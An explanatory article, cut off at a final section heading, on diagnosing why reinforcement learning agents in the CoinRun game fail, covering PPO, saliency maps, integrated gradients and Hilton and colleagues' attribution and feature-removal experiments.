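# Diagnosing why reinforcement learning agents fail: what the agent observed and what it used

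## What has to be explained when an agent fails

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions in pursuit of a reward. The agent may play a video game, steer a robot arm or carry out an office task by writing text. Most trained agents still fail some of the time, and a score shows only that they failed. Anyone who wants to repair the agent, or to judge whether it will work somewhere new, needs to know why. For example, a hazard may have been missing from the agent's input, or the agent's neural network may have misinterpreted a hazard that was there. These failures need different repairs, because further training on the same input does little for an agent whose input lacks the hazard.

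### Observation, action and reward

Training runs as a loop. At each step the environment (a game, say) sends the agent an observation, such as an image of the screen. The agent picks an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number, the reward, together with the next observation. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

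$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a single reward of 1 with γ at 0.99. The reward counts for 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17, so a quicker route gives a slightly higher return. The value of a situation is the return an agent can expect on average from there if it follows its policy.

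In the agents discussed here, the policy is usually a neural network that computes a probability for each available action. The program then picks one action at random according to those probabilities, so the same agent can act differently in the same situation.

### Procgen and the rules of CoinRun

Much of the most detailed work on failures concerns one small game, CoinRun. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not met before. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Between them are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom, all of them deadly. A level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. The game builds each level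 from a seed, a number that fixes the whole layout, so researchers can generate a practically endless supply of levels and reproduce any of them.

CoinRun later became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Every Procgen game gives the agent a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and accepts 15 actions. The levels in every game are randomly generated, which makes it hard to succeed by memorising a sequence of key presses.

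The best agents in the 2018 tests, trained on an unlimited supply of levels, solved about 98 percent of new ones, so a researcher has to search through some sixty levels to find one failure. Successes are also hard to interpret. The Procgen team trained a policy with its observations masked out to find out what score is trivial to reach. In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores, this policy averaged about 5, so it must have reached the coin in roughly half of all levels without any information about them. Reaching the coin is therefore weak evidence that an agent used what was on the screen.

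### The actor acts, the critic only forecasts

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual training method for these agents. PPO is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned value function that estimates the future return from the current observation. In CoinRun, that estimate amounts to a forecast of whether the character will get the coin, discounted for delay. With γ at 0.999, the setting in both CoinRun papers, a coin the character is certain to get is worth 9.5 of its 10 points if it is 50 steps away and about 6.1 if it is 500 steps away.

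PPO alternates between playing and learning. The agent first plays for a fixed number of steps, up to step T, with its current policy. For each recorded step the program then computes an advantage, which in its simplest form is

$$\hat{A}_t = \left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} V(o_T)\right) - V(o_t)$$

where V(o) is the critic's estimate for observation o. The bracket holds the rewards that actually came in, plus a forecast for whatever follows step T. The last term is the forecast at the moment of acting. A positive advantage means that things went better than the critic's forecast, and training makes the chosen action more probable in that situation; a negative one makes it less probable. PPO also limits the size of each change. Let ρ be the action's new probability divided by its old one. The program maximises the average of

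$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

in which "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2 when ε has its common setting of 0.2. If an action had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well, the objective gives no further credit for raising it beyond 0.12 until the agent has played another round.

The critic enters this procedure only through the advantage, which matters only in training. During play, the actor alone turns the observation into action probabilities, so deleting the critic's output from a finished agent would not change how it plays. Researchers still often explain the critic because a single number is easier to study than a set of probabilities, but explaining why the critic's forecast fell does not by itself explain why the character jumped. The actor's behavior can sharply conflict with the critic's estimates. In *Goal Misgeneralization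 in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a CoinRun agent whose actor kept running past the spot where the critic's estimate peaked.

The actor and critic are often only partly separate, however, because they share most of their network. The critic's errors then help shape the shared layers. Any information that the critic uses from those layers is also available to the actor, though the actor may not use it.

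### What a single frame leaves out

An observation may show only part of the state of the world. Murphy gives the example of an agent in a maze that receives an image of a door. Many places in the maze may contain such a door, and each may require a different action. A policy that uses only the current observation cannot tell these places apart, so it is generally not optimal. Basing each action on the entire history of observations and actions would solve this, but the history soon becomes unmanageable. Murphy describes two common shortcuts. Frame stacking gives the network the last few images together, while a recurrent network updates a summary at each step and can in principle retain information from much earlier.

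In CoinRun, a still image of the character in mid-air does not show whether it is rising or falling, yet the best action depends on its velocity. Cobbe and colleagues tried three solutions: frame stacking, a recurrent network, and painting two small squares into the corner of each image, with shades that encode horizontal and vertical speed. Agents could learn adequately with any of these, and learned fastest with the painted squares. The Procgen version dropped the squares, which its makers say made the game significantly harder. Researchers have studied agents in both versions, so it helps to check which one a given result comes from.

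Most Procgen agents choose each action from a single frame and have no memory, so a buzzsaw that was visible one step ago but is now out of sight has no effect on the next action. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues compared such agents with others that had four stacked frames or a recurrent network, and found that average scores were broadly similar in most of the games. But a particular death can still happen because an object left the frame, and one death barely changes an average over thousands of levels.

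### Five causes of a failure

Before the character can avoid a buzzsaw, information about it has to pass from the level to the image, then to the network's internal features, the action probabilities, and finally the chosen action. It can drop out or go wrong at any step. The table gives a CoinRun example of each possible failure and an intervention (a deliberate change to the game, the observation or the network) that would test for it. A proxy, in the third row, is a feature or goal that coincides with the intended one during training but differs from it later.

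| Cause | Example in CoinRun | Intervention that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was hidden | The landing place lies outside the image when the character jumps | Bring it into view and replay the step |
| The feature was not recognised | A buzzsaw is in the image, but the network responds as it would to bare background | Add and remove the buzzsaw, and look for any change inside the network |
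| The feature was recognised but ignored in favour of a proxy | The coin lies in plain view halfway along, and the character runs past it to the end wall | Move the coin and the wall independently |
| The feature went into a bad decision | An approaching enemy triggers a jump, but too early, and the character lands on it | Shift the enemy slightly and see whether the jump shifts too |
| The action was an unlucky draw | The policy gives "jump" 97 percent, and the draw falls on "run right", into a buzzsaw | Draw again many times from the same step |

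Watching the agent rarely shows which row applies. Langosco and colleagues saw trained agents run past the coin, which is equally consistent with an agent failing to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place and with an agent recognising it but running on anyway. Their classification usefully sorts failures by outcome but does not identify the cause. In a capability failure, the agent gets stuck, dies or acts without effect. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent in a new kind of situation but pursues something other than the intended goal.

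Causes also combine. Suppose a policy gives the fatal action only a 1 percent chance at each of ten dangerous moments in a level. The character will die in nearly one attempt out of ten. Bad luck is a correct but not very helpful explanation for each death, because the 1 percent also has a cause. PPO commonly includes a bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives during training, and some of that spread can remain in the finished policy.

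### Attribution in its simplest form

Attribution splits an output of the network into contributions from parts of its input or of a hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the calculation. When the parts are pixels, the result is often a saliency map, an image that marks which areas of the observation most affect the output.

The simplest recipe comes from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a score that is just a weighted sum of the pixels of an image I:

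$$S(I) = w \cdot I + b$$

Here the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance, and the products of weight and pixel add up exactly to the score minus the constant b. A deep network is not a weighted sum. Very close to one particular image I₀, however, it behaves approximately like one, and its weights there are the derivatives of the score:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

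Each derivative measures how fast the score would change if one colour value of one pixel increased slightly. A single backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, computes all the derivatives. A CoinRun image has 4,096 pixels with three colour values each, so there are 12,288 derivatives. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value among its three derivatives. The bright areas on the resulting map are the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

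For an agent, S can be the actor's score for one action or the critic's estimate, and the two maps may look quite different. To explain a jump, one needs the map for "jump". The choice between the raw score and the final probability also matters, because the probability of jumping can rise just from a fall in the score for running.

Because the saliency map uses the absolute values of derivatives, it does not show whether the buzzsaw made a jump more or less likely. Derivatives also describe only the effect of tiny changes. Once the network's response to a buzzsaw has levelled off, making the buzzsaw slightly fainter changes nothing, so the map stays dark there even though removing the buzzsaw might change the action. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by adding up derivatives along a path from a blank baseline to the image. Perturbation saliency avoids derivatives by blurring patches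 of the image and measuring the effect.

A map of the current image, however refined, cannot mark an object that is missing from the image. If the object is present, the map narrows the possible explanations for the failure but can leave more than one. A dark patch over a buzzsaw could mean that the agent did not recognise it or that the agent ignored it. A bright patch could mean that the agent made a bad decision or that a good policy happened to sample a bad action.

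### Why a map still needs a test

A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses the term for explanations generated after the agent has learned, in contrast to policies that people can read directly, such as a set of rules. Post-hoc explanations can be wrong about the network, and their faithfulness is the degree to which they match what it computes. The risk usually lies in the caption a person writes for the map, such as "the agent jumped because it detected the buzzsaw", rather than in the derivatives themselves. The derivatives don't support the caption's step from pixels to objects, or the step it often makes from one frame to the agent's behaviour in general.

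Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, therefore treat such sentences as hypotheses and recommend stating them in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. In CoinRun, the hypothesis might be that buzzsaws are salient, so the agent has learned to detect them and jumps when one is near. A claim in this form can be tested. If the character still jumps at the same spot after the buzzsaw is removed, the claim is false, even if the saliency map highlighted the buzzsaw brightly. The form also makes it easier to spot claims that can't be tested, such as a published statement that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would refute it.

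An intervention compares the agent's responses to two situations that differ in one respect, which a map does not do. Procgen suits this well because the seed fixes the level and the games are deterministic. A researcher can replay the same actions to reach the same moment every time, then remove the buzzsaw and recompute the action probabilities.

The choice of what to change affects what the result can show. Saliency methods work on pixels, and Atrey and colleagues point out that a blurred or masked image may be one the game could never draw, so the network's output for it may mean little. They prefer to change the state of the game and let the game draw the new image. Even this can change more than the researcher intended. Moving the character, for instance, also changes its distance from every enemy and ledge, and any of these changes could explain a difference in its behaviour. Moving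 the coin away from the end wall can also put the agent out of distribution, in a kind of situation that training did not include. The result then shows how the agent behaves there, which may not explain why it failed on an ordinary level.

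## CoinRun: deaths caused by objects the agent could not see

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a CoinRun agent that dies in fewer than one level in a hundred. They built an interface that attributes the agent's forecasts to objects on the screen, and used it to examine individual deaths frame by frame. They also tested their object labels by changing the network's weights and counting the altered agents' deaths by cause. In two of the three deaths they describe, the object that mattered was missing from the image when the agent needed to see it.

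### A network built for inspection

The agent plays the original version of CoinRun, with its speed shown in the corner of the image, and chooses each action from the current image alone. Hilton and colleagues gave it no memory so that they would not have to visualise several frames at once. They trained it with PPO for about 2 billion steps, nearly eight times as many as Cobbe and colleagues used for their basic CoinRun agents.

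Convolutional layers do most of the image processing. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. These numbers are the layer's activations. The network has five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every unit connects to every output of the previous layer. A final step computes ten numbers: the critic's forecast and a score for each of nine actions, three of which do nothing. The actor and critic share all of the network before this step.

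Hilton and colleagues simplified a standard network design to make it easier to interpret. Cutting the convolutional layers from 12 to five seemed to matter most. In the smaller network, the features that respond to whole objects, such as coins and buzzsaws, were concentrated in the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. In the 12-layer network, they were scattered and mixed with features that were harder to interpret. All the results below come from the third layer of the smaller network, and they also depended on training with many different levels. The same method might reveal much less about an agent with an off-the-shelf network.

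The article puts the failure rate at around 1 level in 200, but the failures in its own test of 10,000 levels add up to 0.73 percent, or about 1 level in 137. Buzzsaws account for about half of them (0.37 percent), enemies moving left for 0.16 percent, enemies moving right for 0.12 percent, and multiple or other causes for 0.08 percent. This breakdown shows what the character hit but doesn't explain why.

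### Integrated gradients on a hidden layer

To see which objects raise or lower the critic's forecast, Hilton and colleagues needed a way to divide one number among thousands of activations. Derivatives alone do this badly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x grows from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so a derivative-based map attributes none of the output to x, even though only x could have raised it.

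Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which instead averages the derivative along the path from the baseline to the input. With a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is one half. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, the full rise in the output.

The same recipe works from a hidden layer onward. Let A be the part of the network that turns an observation x into the activations a = A(x) of the third convolutional layer, and let F be the rest of the network up to the critic's forecast, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The attribution of activation i is

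$$\text{attr}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The number α works like a dimmer switch. At 0 the whole layer is silent, and at 1 every activation has its actual strength. The attributions add up to a meaningful total because of the chain rule. As the switch turns, the forecast changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F(\alpha a) = \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)$$

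Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the forecast, F(a) − F(0). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. Hence

$$\sum_i \text{attr}_i = V(x) - F(0)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. They recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. In CoinRun, the critic's forecast is close to its average when the layer's activations are set to zero, so the attributions instead explain how far the current forecast is from a typical one. Hilton and colleagues call the positive attributions "good news" and the negative ones "bad news".

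A toy case with two activations shows the arithmetic. Suppose a₁ responds to coins and a₂ to buzzsaws, and the forecast is F(a₁, a₂) = a₁(1 − a₂). In the current image a₁ is 1 and a₂ is 0.5, so the forecast is 0.5, and F(0, 0) is 0. The derivative with respect to a₁ is 1 − a₂, which along the path equals 1 − 0.5α and averages 0.75. The derivative with respect to a₂ is −a₁, which along the path equals −α and averages −0.5. Multiplying each average by its activation gives

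$$\text{attr}_1 = 1 \times 0.75 = 0.75, \qquad \text{attr}_2 = 0.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.25$$

and the two add up to 0.5, as they should. The cheaper recipe of multiplying each activation by the derivative at the end point gives 0.5 and −0.5. These add up to 0, as if there were no forecast to explain. In practice a program can only sample the path. Hilton and colleagues used ten points (α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), which in the toy case would give 0.725 and −0.275, a total of 0.45.

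Completeness determines the total but not how to divide it between the coin and the buzzsaw. If the coin's activation went up first and the buzzsaw's second, the coin's part would be 1 and the buzzsaw's −0.5. In the opposite order, they would be 0.5 and 0. Both pairs also add up to 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path on the grounds that no other single-path method always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles.

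The attributions also don't predict what an intervention would do. In the toy case, removing the buzzsaw would raise the forecast by 0.5, twice the size of its attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to every method that has both completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients. For reasonably flexible networks, these attributions can do no better than random guessing at showing, for example, whether the output would go up or down with a feature. The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks of a given type, so it does not prove that any particular CoinRun map is misleading. But the fact that a map's attributions add up correctly is not evidence that its caption is right. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the network again, many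 times if necessary.

### From thousands of numbers to a few objects

The third layer gives an attribution for each of 32 channels at every position in the image, which is too many numbers for a person to follow through a level. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) had the same problem with a network that classifies photographs. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, they used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the numbers to a few groups, computing new groups for every image. Hilton and colleagues instead computed one set of groups from a few thousand observations, so each colour in their interface means the same thing in every frame.

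The method starts from a large table M, with one row for each position in each sampled observation and one column for each channel. It looks for two much smaller tables whose product comes close to M:

$$M \approx W H$$

Each row of H describes a group as a set of weights on the 32 channels. Each row of W gives the amount of each group present at one position. No entry in either table may be negative, so groups can add to one another but never cancel, which tends to make them easier for people to interpret. Attributions can be negative, so Hilton and colleagues split each row of attributions into its positive and negative parts. A row with 0.04 for one channel and −0.02 for another becomes two rows, (0.04, 0) and (0, 0.02).

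They also tried factorising the activations instead of the attributions. Activations show what the network responds to, so a channel that responds strongly to scenery would get its own group even if the scenery had no effect on the forecast. Factorising attributions gives the limited number of groups to the channels that affect the forecast. Four groups were enough to separate buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left, with the fourth group mixing the character and enemies moving right. Each group consisted almost entirely of a single channel, so the factorisation mainly picked out the most influential channels.

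Hilton and colleagues named each group themselves, by collecting the patches of real game images that produced the strongest responses and describing what the patches had in common. They had first tried a standard technique for photo classifiers, which starts from random noise and adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen unit. On CoinRun, every variation they tried produced only "featureless clouds of color". *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, cites their work to support the claim that techniques for interpreting vision networks often fail on agents that learn from images.

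A label based on the image patches that activate a feature most strongly can be too narrow. For one feature, those patches all contained buzzsaws, but the feature often responds to platforms without them. A feature can also have different roles in different parts of the image. The coin feature responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square when the square is white, which means the character is running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the corner where that square is drawn, so the network can use the same channel for coins and velocity.

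The finished interface plays back a level with the groups overlaid in colour, next to the critic's forecast, the action probabilities and the action the program sampled. Attribution is concentrated in a few places, so few areas are coloured. In one example, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80 percent of the total absolute attribution.

### Three deaths, step by step

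Hilton and colleagues examined a few of the agent's failures and could usually explain them. The agent often failed because it had no memory, and an unlucky draw from its action probabilities commonly contributed. They describe three deaths in detail.

In the first, the character is in the air with a buzzsaw ahead. An enemy passes in front of the buzzsaw and hides it in the agent's input image. While the buzzsaw is hidden, the agent steers too far to the right. The buzzsaw reappears when the enemy moves on, but the character can no longer avoid it because the left and right keys have less effect in the air than on the ground.

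This death was caused by a hidden feature, the first of the five causes. The buzzsaw was on the screen before the enemy covered it, so an agent with memory could have taken it into account. More training on single frames could at best teach this agent to be careful near any enemy that might have something behind it. A good test would leave the enemy in place and draw the buzzsaw in front of it. Deleting the enemy would also uncover the buzzsaw, but the agent responds to enemies too, so a change in its steering could be due to either the missing enemy or the visible buzzsaw.

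In the second death, the character's jump falls short. The image is always centred on the character, so as the character rises, the scene slides down and the target platform leaves the bottom of the image. Without the platform in view, the agent does not move far enough to the right, and the character misses the landing. The platform is a hidden feature as well, though here the character's own movement took it out of view. The velocity squares still show how fast the character is travelling, but they cannot show how far away the platform is.

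A taller image would prevent this death but not the buzzsaw death, whereas memory could help with both. However, Cobbe and colleagues found that CoinRun agents with stacked frames or a recurrent network did worse on new levels than agents that got their speed from the painted squares. A stack of four frames would also help only if the object had been visible within the last few steps.

The third death depends on a quirk of the controls. After the agent presses "up", the character does not jump until the next action that is not "up", even if that action does nothing. The agent can therefore put off a jump only by pressing "up" again or by cancelling it with "down". But "down" also makes the character step off a box if it is standing on one. The agent pressed "down", in Hilton and colleagues' reading to delay a jump, and the character stepped off its box and onto an enemy.

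The image seems to have contained everything essential, since the character is always at the centre of the view and the enemy was close enough for it to land on. Most likely, the agent used this information but made a bad decision, although an unlucky draw from the policy's action probabilities could look exactly the same. The probability of "down" at that step would help distinguish the two. If it was 60 percent, the policy itself was the problem, whereas if it was 2 percent, the death was mostly due to the draw. The claim that the agent was delaying a jump needs a separate test because it describes a purpose. One could check whether the agent also cancels jumps with "down" when an enemy is at a similar distance on flat ground, where doing so is harmless.

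| Death | What went wrong | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a buzzsaw | A moving enemy covered the buzzsaw | Hidden feature |
| Jump that falls short | The platform slid below the image | Hidden feature |
| Step from a box onto an enemy | "Down" moved the character off the box | Bad decision, perhaps with an unlucky draw |

These explanations are plausible, and the first two follow closely from what the images contain, but they rest on watching the replay and reading the attributions. Hilton and colleagues list exploring counterfactuals, by changing the situation and watching the result, as a question for further research. They also say that they hand-picked the examples. At the measured failure rate, the agent would fail about 73 of 10,000 levels, so three hand-picked cases cannot show what share of failures involve hidden objects. Estimating that share would require a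 random sample of deaths and a fixed rule for classifying them.

### Looking for errors that do not kill

Deaths are easy to find, but a network can also misread an image without any visible consequence. To find such moments, Hilton and colleagues searched for steps that turned out much better or worse than the critic's forecast. They used generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for training. It starts from the surprise at a single step, which is the reward plus the discounted new forecast, minus the old forecast:

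$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

The advantage estimate adds up this surprise and the later ones, with weights that shrink over time:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

If λ is 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel out, leaving only the rewards, the first forecast and any final forecast, as in the simple advantage formula for PPO. Hilton and colleagues kept the training values of γ (0.999) and λ (0.95). With these values, the weight given to a surprise halves about every 13 steps into the future.

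An extreme estimate can mean that something unexpected happened in the game or that the forecast was wrong. The estimates for the preceding steps differ between the two cases. Suppose the forecast stands at 95 percent, jumps to 98 percent for one step and drops back. Ignoring the small effect of γ, the surprise is +0.03 on the way up and −0.03 on the way down. The step with the high forecast gets an estimate of about −0.03, as if the agent had just made a mistake. The step before it gets 0.03 − 0.95 × 0.03, which is almost zero, so only the misread frame has a clearly negative estimate. When a buzzsaw comes out from behind an enemy, however, the forecast should fall and stay low, which gives the preceding steps negative estimates too.

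The search found two cases in which the network responded to an object that was not there, which Hilton and colleagues call hallucinations. In one, the forecast rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step. The attributions pointed to a curved yellow-brown background shape that was next to a wall and that the network treated as a coin. In the other, the forecast fell from 94 to 85 percent for one step. A grey-blue version of the character, crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature. The image also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the effect came from the character.

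Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network identifies objects from small arrangements of pixels. This works in nearly all CoinRun images because the game draws its objects from a small set of pictures, but a character and the background can occasionally combine to look like an object. None of the five causes covers this error, in which the network detects something that isn't there. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, but a longer one might well have done so, because the actor receives the same third-layer features as the critic.

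The attributions are less reliable in such unusual frames. In the false buzzsaw frame, most features had both large positive and large negative attributions, and Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. A considerable part of the attribution in frames like this often fell outside all the groups, possibly because the factorisation gives every frame equal weight, so rare frames have little influence on it. This is a problem for studying failures, since unusual frames are often the ones that most need explaining. For the false buzzsaw, one could redraw the character in beige or green, two of its other colours in the game, and see whether the drop in the forecast disappears.

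### Removing a feature from the network

The strongest evidence in the study comes from changing the network. If one group carries information about buzzsaws, removing that group should make the agent run into buzzsaws more often but otherwise play as before. Hilton and colleagues tested this for buzzsaws and for enemies moving left.

A group corresponds to a direction v in the space of the 32 channels. The edit removes whatever part of the activations lies along that direction before the next convolutional layer uses them. The matrix that does this is

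$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. With two channels and v = (0, 1), for example, P turns the activations (3, 2) into (3, 0). Hilton and colleagues built P into the weights of the next layer, so the edited network runs exactly like the original and needs no further training. Because each group was almost a single channel, the edit came close to disconnecting that channel. The network has no connections that skip a layer, so the removed signal could not reach the outputs by a side route.

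Each network then played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in failure, broken down by what the character hit. The last row shows the original network's results when the game does not draw the buzzsaws.

| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
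| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common, and no other kind of death increased. Random damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such a selective effect. The result is also some evidence that findings about the critic apply to the actor. Hilton and colleagues found the direction by explaining the critic's forecast, but removing it changed how the character moved, so the actor must rely on it too.

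The enemy edit was slightly less selective. It raised deaths by left-moving enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 percent, but it also raised deaths by right-moving enemies from 0.12 to 0.97 percent. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction. An enemy may be moving left when the character commits to a jump and right when they collide. The feature targeted by the edit may also carry some information about enemies in general. Counting deaths by the enemy's direction of movement a few steps before the collision would help to distinguish these explanations.

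The last row of the table shows the effect of complete blindness to buzzsaws. When the game did not draw them, the original agent died on them in 32.20 percent of levels. Making buzzsaws invisible raised deaths by about 31.8 percentage points and the edit raised them by about 12.4, so by this measure the edit made the agent roughly 39 percent blind to buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues reached around 50 percent by repeating the procedure, but going further began to harm the agent's other abilities. They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Their factorisation of the same layer's activations, this time into 16 groups, supports this because it produced one group they labelled as buzzsaws and another they labelled as buzzsaws or platforms.

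The remaining half matters for diagnosis. If an agent behaves almost the same after a researcher removes a feature, it may still have been using that feature and have a second source for the same information. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model is disabled, another increases its effect and partly makes up for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) finds that the compensating parts were already at work before the removal. In CoinRun the edit comes after the third layer, so the other channels of that layer respond to any given image exactly as they did before the edit, and any information they carry about buzzsaws was already there.

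The edits confirm two object labels but do not test the explanations of the three deaths, which depend on what particular frames contained and what the agent would have done if it had seen a different image. Both edits also made the agent perform worse, and Hilton and colleagues leave open whether the same technique could repair an agent.

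## CoinRun with few levels: agents that rely on the background

Hilton and colleagues trained the agent whose deaths they explained on a great many different levels, but they also trained agents on a fixed set of only 100. These agents solved nearly every training level but just 62 to 64 percent of new ones. In the attribution interface, the features behind the critic's forecast responded to irrelevant background objects, and the forecast rose smoothly during a level. Hilton and colleagues suggest that the network had memorised how many steps were left.

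### Why a smooth forecast is suspicious

A perfect forecast would also rise smoothly, because discounting takes less off the coin's 10 points as the character gets closer. Over short distances, it would climb almost linearly, by about 0.01 points per step. No critic could reliably match this rise on an unfamiliar level, because the image doesn't show how far away the coin is or what lies in between. A critic that does match it has probably recognised the level.

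*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) explains why training rewards this kind of recognition. Its example is Ninja, another Procgen game, which has a single 10-point goal at the right. Two levels open with the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one. With a discount factor of 0.999, the correct value estimates at the start are therefore about 9.76 and 9.51. The correct action in both is to move right. The critic has to use the background to get both values right, even though the actor can ignore it.

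Their PPO agent, trained on 200 levels, predicted a higher value for the black level. Its predictions also rose almost linearly through a Ninja level, while the predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. In two other games, Plunder and Maze, agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics but scored better on new levels.

What the critic learns can affect the actor because the two usually share layers. Raileanu and Fergus tested this by giving the critic its own network and training the actor's network to predict advantages instead of values. Across Procgen, scores on new levels averaged about 62 percent higher than ordinary PPO's, even though the separate critic's predictions still rose linearly. A variant whose actor network predicted values did worse on new levels in the four games they compared, which suggests that training the actor's network to predict values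 partly explains PPO's lower scores.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much information the hidden features of Procgen agents contain about which training level the agent is in. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the critic's features contained 35 percent more of this information than the features of a shared network, and the actor's contained 20 percent less. This is a reason for caution about the 100-level CoinRun agent, whose attributions explain the critic's forecast. They show that the critic relied on the background, but not how much the actor did.

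### Scoring features from 100 to 100,000 levels

Hilton and colleagues then trained two agents at each of seven settings for the number of training levels. The interface produced eight features for each agent, and two researchers independently scored how interpretable the features were. They considered whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the forecast made sense. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the results for the first and second agent.

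| Training levels | New levels solved (%) | Features interpretable, researcher 1 (%) | Features interpretable, researcher 2 (%) | Mean of the four scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8, 64.1 | 52.5, 15 | 8.75, 3.75 | 20 |
| 300 | 67.0, 67.6 | 22.5, 13.75 | 8.75, 6.25 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 74.9, 73.5 | 11.25, 15 | 10, 21.25 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 89.9, 90.4 | 45, 23.75 | 26.25, 45 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 97.5, 97.4 | 90, 53.75 | 56.25, 72.5 | 68 |
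| 30,000 | 98.7, 98.9 | 75, 90 | 90, 83.75 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99.3, 99.4 | 91.25, 96.25 | 70, 77.5 | 84 |

All 14 agents solved more than 99 percent of their training levels, so the training score alone would not have shown any difference between them.

The interpretability scores are noisy. One researcher gave the first 100-level agent 52.5 percent and the other gave it 8.75. Without the high score, the mean at 100 levels would be 9 percent instead of 20, and the means would rise steadily up to 30,000 levels. The scores are therefore weak evidence about any differences between 100 and 1,000 levels. This noise is much too small to explain the later rise, since the highest score at 1,000 levels is 21.25 percent and the lowest at 30,000 is 75.

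Hilton and colleagues point out two flaws in their study and call the results mainly illustrative. The researchers did not know the number of levels but could partly guess it from the smoothness of the forecast. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces some selection bias.

Another problem is that a feature lost credit under the scoring rule if it made background objects relevant to the forecast, even if a person could easily tell what it responded to. An agent that relies on the background would therefore score badly partly because of how the rule is defined. Separate scores for whether a person can tell what a feature detects and whether what it detects ought to matter would show whether agents trained on few levels have obscure features or clear features that detect the wrong things.

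### The diversity hypothesis

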